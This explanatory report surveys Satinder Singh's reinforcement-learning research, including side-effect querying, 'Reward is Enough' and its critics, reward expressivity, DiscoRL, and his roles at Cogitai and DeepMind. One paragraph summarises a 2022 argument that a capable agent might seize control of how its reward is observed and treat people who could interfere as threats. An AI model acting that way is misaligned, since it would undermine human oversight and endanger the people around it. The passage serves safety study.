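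The guarantees assume that θ stays the same, that the agent knows how its actions work in each task, and that the person demonstrates the best behaviour and notices when the agent's is clearly worse. Amin and colleagues wrote that a flaw the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This view is reasonable for matters of taste, but less so for harm that shows up later.

Other researchers have examined the assumption that people act optimally. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from the errors they make, even if one prefers the simplest explanation. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can reveal a person's reward up to a constant. They assumed that the person picks better actions more often, but not always,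 according to a known formula, so their result depends on having the right formula for human error.

### Asking before changing things

An agent can also ask its user which changes they object to. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, presented in 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh considered a robot that sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It changes nothing in the last group without permission. This is safe but can be slow, so the robot may interrupt its user once to ask about at most k features.

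Suppose a household robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route takes 10 seconds but dirties a carpet. The robot could instead open a door and then either move box A out of the way (14 seconds), move box B (16 seconds) or walk around both (20 seconds). A safe route, which changes nothing, takes 30 seconds. The boxes might hold something fragile, and the robot doesn't know whether its user minds it moving them, opening the door or dirtying the carpet. The layout is based on one in the paper, with the safe route and the times added for illustration.

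The robot first works out which features are worth asking about. It plans as if it could change anything, and finds the carpet route. It then plans with the carpet off limits, finds the route past box A, and keeps ruling out features that appear in its plans until no new ones appear. A third box and a back door are not in any plan, so asking about them could not help. This leaves four features, which the user could allow or forbid in 16 combinations, but the robot needs only five plans to cover them all.

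It then compares the possible questions. For each question q, it looks for the situation in which it would most regret not having asked a different question q′ of the same length:

maximum regret of q = max [ u(q′, C) − u(q, C) ], taken over all q′ and C

C is the set of features that the user would in fact allow the robot to change, and u(q, C) is the value of the best route open to it after it has asked q and heard the answer. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. If it can ask about two features, the comparison is:

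| Question about | Worst case | Time after this question | Time after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | User allows the door and box A, but not the carpet | 20 s | 14 s | 6 s |
| Carpet and either box | User allows the door and box A, but not the carpet | 30 s | 14 s | 16 s |
| Any pair without the carpet | User allows only the carpet | 30 s | 10 s | 20 s |

So the robot asks about the carpet and the door. If the user allows only the door, it walks around the boxes. If the user allows neither, it takes the 30-second route.

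Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot received no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty for crossing any other square, and there was always one safe path. They compared their algorithm with an exhaustive search over the relevant features. The algorithm always found an equally good question, and was much faster than the search when questions were longer.

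They also compared it with a greedy method that adds features to a question step by step. The greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, and every method did well when the robot could ask about almost all of them. The new algorithm had its largest advantage when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask whether it could leave a door open or had to close it afterwards. With the greedy method, the robot asked both of its questions about the door. With the new algorithm, it asked about the door and the carpet, since closing a door takes only one step and knowing about the carpet was more useful. All of these tests were simulations, with no real users answering questions.

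A poor question cannot make the robot unsafe, because it still acts only on explicit permission. On a large problem, it can use a rough approximation to choose what to ask, though it may then miss a faster route. But this method needs a safe route to start from. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) addressed robots without one in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. In simulations, this took nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy.

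Both methods assume that the robot has an accurate model of its surroundings and a list of features that the user understands. If an open door lets the cat out and the cat isn't on the list, the user has to think of the cat when the robot asks about the door. The methods also treat each permission as separate, although someone who minds one box being moved probably minds the others being moved too. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a robot could ask about one box as a representative of all of them, and left a fuller treatment to future work.

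In 2019, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli took a different approach that needs no list of permissions. They penalised an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals, such as breaking something it might later need. The designer has to choose those other goals and the size of the penalty, and the user cannot decide which particular changes are allowed.

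### Public statements

Singh presented the research on side effects at a 2017 workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence. His best-documented comment on AI's wider prospects came out the same year, when *Nature* asked for reactions to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Singh wrote one half of the resulting commentary, *Learning to play Go from scratch* (Singh, Okun and Jackson, 2017). Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson, of the American Go Association, wrote the other half, about what the program meant for Go players.

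In *A big step for AI*, Singh called AlphaGo Zero one of the biggest advances so far in applying RL. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from expert human games and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and beat that version 100–0. It had trained for three days instead of several months, on 4.9 million games instead of 30 million. Singh thought the results suggested that systems based on RL can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

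He was less impressed by the media's interest in a contest between AI and humans. He wrote that the result was "not the beginning of any end" because AlphaGo Zero, like every other successful AI up to then, knew and could do very little compared with humans or even other animals. He was describing the AI of 2017 and made no forecast. His argument is weaker now that general-purpose language models can handle a far wider range of tasks than a Go program.

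Singh's papers contain a few remarks on safety. In 2017 Amin and colleagues, including Singh, noted that articles on AI safety often raised the problem of misspecified rewards but mostly discussed broad ethical concerns and possible research directions. They offered mathematics and algorithms for one part of the problem and took no position on how likely a catastrophe was.

Chauhan's 2025 interview was about the origins of the Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making meeting, which Singh co-founded. Cogitai, a company he also co-founded, made a corporate safety pledge, but Singh himself has made no confirmed public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation. It is also unconfirmed whether he signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, or any of the Future of Life Institute's open letters.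 His role at CHAI shows he was willing to work on the control of advanced AI, but not how dangerous he thinks such systems are.

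## What has Singh done at Cogitai and DeepMind, and what is Singh's role now?

### Cogitai

In September 2015, while still running Michigan's AI Lab, Singh founded the company Cogitai with Mark Ring and Peter Stone. Ring had written a doctoral thesis on continual learning, in which an agent keeps building new skills on old ones. Stone, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was known for teams of football-playing robots. Singh became chief scientist and chief technology officer, according to a Sony press release (2016). Sony invested in Cogitai in May 2016, but neither company disclosed the amount.

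The founders wanted to build systems that learn how the world works from their own experience. In Cogitai's announcement (2016), Singh predicted that such a system would discover many human concepts and skills by itself, with uses ranging from games to space exploration. Stone promised a "safety-first path", and the company said it would work with specialists in safety and ethics. The announcement did not include any tests, limits or outside reviewers, so it is hard to say what the pledge required.

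In February 2019 Cogitai launched Continua, a cloud service that let customers apply RL to their own systems. The customer chose a measure of performance, and a learning agent tried actions to improve it. BigDATAwire's *Putting Continual Learning on AI's Map* (2019) named Ring, Stone and Pete Wurman among the founders and did not mention Singh. He may have left by then, but the date of his departure is unconfirmed. Sony appears to have absorbed Cogitai into Sony AI, a research company it launched in late 2019, but the date and terms of the deal are unconfirmed. Stone and Wurman took senior posts at Sony AI.

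The biography in Sony's press release mentions Singh's degree from Delhi, his job at Harlequin and his move to Michigan in 2002, all of which university pages leave out. It also lists him as a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

### The move to DeepMind

Singh appears to have joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019 or a little earlier, though no official source gives a date. The University of Michigan's list of his papers has four from 2019 that he wrote with several DeepMind researchers, including David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo. Joint papers do not prove employment, but they continued every year after that, often with Singh's Michigan students as co-authors. His five-year term in the Toyota chair ran until September 2023, so he probably worked at both Michigan and DeepMind for most of it.

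### "Reward is Enough"

At Michigan, Singh had studied which reward a designer should give an agent. In *Reward is Enough* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton considered what abilities an agent needs to collect the reward it is given. They proposed that intelligence, including abilities such as perception, memory, language and social skills, serves to maximise reward.

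One of their examples was a squirrel rewarded only for food. To eat well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen has to tell clean plates from dirty ones and know where they belong. It can do better if it understands enough conversation to predict the next mess, or persuades children to make less mess. Neither reward is defined in terms of memory or language, but the agent needs them because its surroundings are complicated.

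Researchers usually treat each ability as a separate problem with its own measure of success. Silver and colleagues argued that a single goal would also explain what each ability is for and how the abilities fit together. Their main evidence came from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Earlier Go programmers had worked separately on openings, local fights and endgames, but AlphaZero became strong at all of them by learning to maximize that one reward.

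*Reward is Enough* also suggests that the choice of reward might matter little. An agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected would have to identify and carry pebbles. To collect more, it might study the tides, recruit people, build machines or set up a company. The emphasis is sharply different from that of Singh's earlier experiments, in which an agent ate well only if its penalty for thirst was exactly the right size. The two positions are compatible, because the earlier agents were weak learners with short lives and *Reward is Enough* is about powerful learners.

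The paper's bolder claim is a conjecture that powerful agents could learn most or all of these abilities by trial and error, and so achieve artificial general intelligence. Silver and colleagues did not prove this or guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they acknowledged that one can construct environments where learning fails. A kitchen robot handling real plates around children cannot practice as AlphaZero did, by playing millions of games against itself in a perfect simulator.

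The explanatory part is hard to refute, since almost any useful ability can be said in hindsight to serve some reward. Language models show that an agent can acquire a wide range of abilities without starting from reward, since they first learn to predict human text and are only then improved with RL. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which claims that reward is sufficient but not that it is necessary.

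### Objections to a single reward

Peter Vamplew and colleagues published a rebuttal, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, in 2022. They accepted that intelligent agents pursue rewards but denied that a single number per step can capture what people or animals want. Animals have several drives, and people care about several things without simply adding them up.

Silver and colleagues had already written that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a kitchen robot can clean noisily all night, which scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, or do nothing, which scores 0 and 10. It can also work gently and score 4 on both. If the owner gives cleanliness a weight w between 0 and 1, the three options are worth:

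10w, 10(1 − w) and 4

One of the first two options is always worth at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot work gently. But an owner who cares most about whichever objective is doing worse would prefer that it work gently.

A single reward can still produce the compromise if the robot tracks both scores and receives the lower one as its reward in the morning. But the robot then learns only that trade-off. If the owner goes away and stops caring about noise, the robot has to learn again, whereas an agent that had learned about the two objectives separately could adjust at once. Vamplew and colleagues considered this flexibility important for safety because designers are unlikely to get the trade-off right the first time.

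Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) tested the idea mathematically and proved that rewards based only on the current state and action cannot express most tasks with several objectives or most attitudes to risk. They also examined tasks that depend on what an agent *could* do, such as never entering a state from which it can't return to its starting point. A designer can write the reward for such a task in advance only if they know exactly how the environment works, because they have to identify the dangerous states and penalise them.

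Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) raised a more serious concern, though not in direct reply to Silver and colleagues. An agent observes its reward through a physical process, such as a number on a screen. If it is capable enough, it may find that taking control of this process brings more reward than doing the task, and that people who could interfere are a threat. Their argument depends on several assumptions about how the agent learns and plans, but *Reward is Enough* offers no defence against it. The pebble collector would be highly intelligent on the paper's account even if people objected to how it got its pebbles.

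Singh and his co-authors do not appear to have published a joint reply to these critics, but Singh had himself helped establish one of the limits on reward.

### What a Markov reward cannot express

In the prize-winning paper *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel, Singh and five co-authors studied which tasks a designer can describe with a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action.

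Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a bathroom. In each room it can use a red cloth or a blue one. For hygiene it must use different colours in the two rooms, but its owner doesn't mind which colour goes where. Let K be the reward for using a given cloth in the kitchen and B the reward for using it in the bathroom. The robot has four possible policies:

| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
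|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | K(red) + B(blue) |
| Blue | Red | Yes | K(blue) + B(red) |
| Red | Red | No | K(red) + B(red) |
| Blue | Blue | No | K(blue) + B(blue) |

The two acceptable policies together earn the same reward as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both earn more than both unacceptable policies. If the owner gives the acceptable policies equal reward, at least one unacceptable policy earns as much or more.

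The same conclusion holds when the robot's choice of cloth affects where it goes next, provided that a policy must be optimal from both rooms to count as optimal. If red–blue and blue–red are both optimal, then red and blue are each a best choice in both the kitchen and the bathroom. Any combination of best choices is optimal, including red in both rooms.

The owner could reward only red in the kitchen and blue in the bathroom, which gives an acceptable policy but rules out the other acceptable policy for no good reason. Alternatively, the owner could let the robot remember the last cloth it used and reward it for switching. Both acceptable policies are then optimal, and neither unacceptable one is. The reward is still Markov, but the state now includes the last cloth used.

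Abel and his co-authors proved that similar failures occur when a designer wants to rank policies or possible courses of events. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to make them equally good and better than any policy that departs from one of them in a single state, so it doesn't need to compare every possible policy. The policies that depart from red–blue in a single state are red–red and blue–blue, and the algorithm would find that the requirements conflict.

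This result does not refute *Reward is Enough*. Silver and colleagues distinguished their hypothesis from Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", that maximising a sum of rewards can capture everything we mean by goals. The cloth example challenges the older hypothesis, at least when the designer cannot add memory to the state. *Reward is Enough* concerns the abilities an agent develops by pursuing some reward, and a robot rewarded for red–blue may need just as much intelligence. But the result matters to anyone who wants to use such an agent, because a reward that makes it capable may still fail to describe the task.

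Another 2021 paper that Singh co-wrote, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, offers a partial remedy. If a robot should divide its time equally between two rooms, a fixed reward for each room cannot make an equal split the only best policy, but a changing reward can if it is higher for the room where the robot has spent less time. Tom Zahavy, Singh and their co-authors showed how to find such rewards for a broad class of goals, including exploring evenly and imitating someone else's behaviour.

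### From learned rewards to learned algorithms

Much of Singh's other work at DeepMind aimed to replace hand-designed parts of RL with learned ones. The University of Michigan's list includes papers on learning which questions an agent should try to answer (2019), which intrinsic reward it should have (2020) and which options it should use (2021). The last of these addressed the problem that Singh, Sutton and Precup had left open in the 1990s. In the 2020 paper, Zeyu Zheng and colleagues found that a reward learned with one kind of agent could help other kinds, because it captured what to aim for rather than how to do it.

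Singh also worked with Christopher Grimm, André Barreto and Silver on what an agent's model of the world should include. A model usually predicts as much as possible, but an agent with limited capacity may waste that capacity on irrelevant detail. For example, if a lamp flickers beside a corridor but has no effect on a robot there, leaving the lamp out of the robot's model doesn't change the values it gives. Under their "value equivalence principle", a model is good enough if it yields the same value updates as the real environment for the policies and value functions that matter to the agent.

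In the largest project in this line of work, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), including Singh and Silver, replaced the learning rule. They published the work in *Nature* as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Junhyuk Oh, Singh's former student at Michigan, had led a smaller version of the project in 2020.

In Q-learning, a person chose what the agent predicts (the value of each action) and how it corrects the prediction. In the new system, DiscoRL, a neural network determines both. This "meta-network" receives the agent's predictions and rewards and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. Some of the predictions have no meaning at the start, so the meta-network can determine how they are used. At first its weights are random and the agents learn nothing useful.

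The researchers then improved the meta-network by meta-learning, which means learning the learning rule from the experience of many agents. Hundreds of agents could train in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. The system measured how well they performed after learning and worked out how a small change in the rule would have affected the result:

effect of the rule on performance = effect of the rule on the agent × effect of the agent on performance

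A rule with only one adjustable part, the step size α, shows how this works. Suppose an agent has one parameter θ, currently 0, and its performance is −(θ − 3)², so the best value is 3. The learning rule moves θ by 2α. If α is 0.5, θ becomes 1. Increasing α raises θ at a rate of 2, and increasing θ from there improves performance at a rate of 4. The product, 8, is positive, so the system should increase α. DiscoRL does the same calculation for all the weights of the meta-network and over many steps of learning, which requires far more computing power.

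Oh and colleagues first trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games. They measured performance on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, dropped the top and bottom quarters of the results, and averaged the rest. Disco57 scored 13.86, higher than any existing rule designed by people. Since Disco57 was trained on these same games, the tests on other tasks are better evidence that the rule is generally useful.

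In those tests, new agents learned from scratch with Disco57, which no longer changed. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, they outperformed all published methods. In NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, they would have placed third in a 2021 competition, without the specialised knowledge of the game that the leading entries used. Oh and colleagues then trained a second rule, Disco103, on the Atari games, ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached human level on the survival game Crafter, which was not used to train either rule, and came close to the best published result on the puzzle game Sokoban.

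The gain from adding environments suggests that more varied training would improve the rule further. Some of the invented predictions anticipated large rewards and changes in how decisively the agent would act. But people still chose the meta-network's inputs and the kind of output it could produce, so it could discover only algorithms that fit those choices.

DiscoRL has the same two levels as the optimal reward framework, but it keeps the rewards fixed and searches for the learning rule. It does not help a designer who has chosen the wrong reward, and may make an agent better at pursuing that reward.

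### Measuring how much an agent can change

By 2025 Singh was also working on the more basic question of what makes something an agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) compares empowerment with plasticity. Empowerment is how much an agent can influence what it later observes. A car with a full tank has more of it than a car with an empty one. Plasticity is how much an agent's observations influence what it later does.

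The mathematics treats the agent and its environment as two systems exchanging signals, so their roles can be swapped. An agent's plasticity is the influence its environment has over it, and therefore equals the environment's empowerment. Abel and colleagues also proved that an agent's plasticity and empowerment add up to the total information shared by the two sequences of signals.

Suppose the agent and environment take turns sending a 0 or a 1, with the agent going first, until each has sent ten. The two sequences can share at most 10 bits. If the agent chooses at random and the environment copies it, all 10 bits flow from agent to environment and the agent learns nothing. If the environment chooses at random and the agent copies each signal on its next turn, 9 bits flow from environment to agent and the agent controls nothing. More control can therefore mean less learning, and vice versa,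 which designers of continually learning agents have to take into account. Abel and colleagues speculated that a system is an agent exactly when it has some ability to learn from its environment and some control over it.

### Singh's present role

That paper, from May 2025, lists Google DeepMind as Singh's only affiliation, but a month later Chauhan still placed him at Michigan as well. The University of Michigan page that lists him as a professor is undated, so it is unclear whether the professorship is still active.

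In Chauhan's interview, Singh recalled that the idea for the Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making meeting came up in a taxi to the airport after an event for Barto's retirement. Yael Niv, a neuroscientist at Princeton, knew of a university programme that could fund it, and she and Singh founded the meeting with Sutton and Peter Dayan. A separate RL conference has also existed since 2024, and Singh wondered whether the field could sustain both. He wanted the older meeting to focus on conversation between computer scientists, neuroscientists and psychologists.

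The latest dated evidence of Singh's work at DeepMind is *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, December 2025), which describes an agent that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds. The paper lists "Satinder Singh Baveja" in the team, but the list is alphabetical and gives no roles, so his contribution is unknown.

Several of Singh's close collaborators have since left DeepMind. DeepMind confirmed Silver's departure in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026). Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence through RL, so it is something of a practical test of the conjecture in *Reward is Enough*. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. Kahn reported in September, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*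 (2026), that Oh joined as a cofounder and will run its RL work. Sutton has also started a new lab.

Kahn did not name Singh among the cofounders, but that doesn't show that he stayed at DeepMind. There is also no sign that he succeeded Silver as head of its RL team. An undated DeepMind job advertisement names Tom Schaul, another co-author of the plasticity paper, as the team's leader. Singh's job title, and whether he still worked at DeepMind in late 2026, are unconfirmed.
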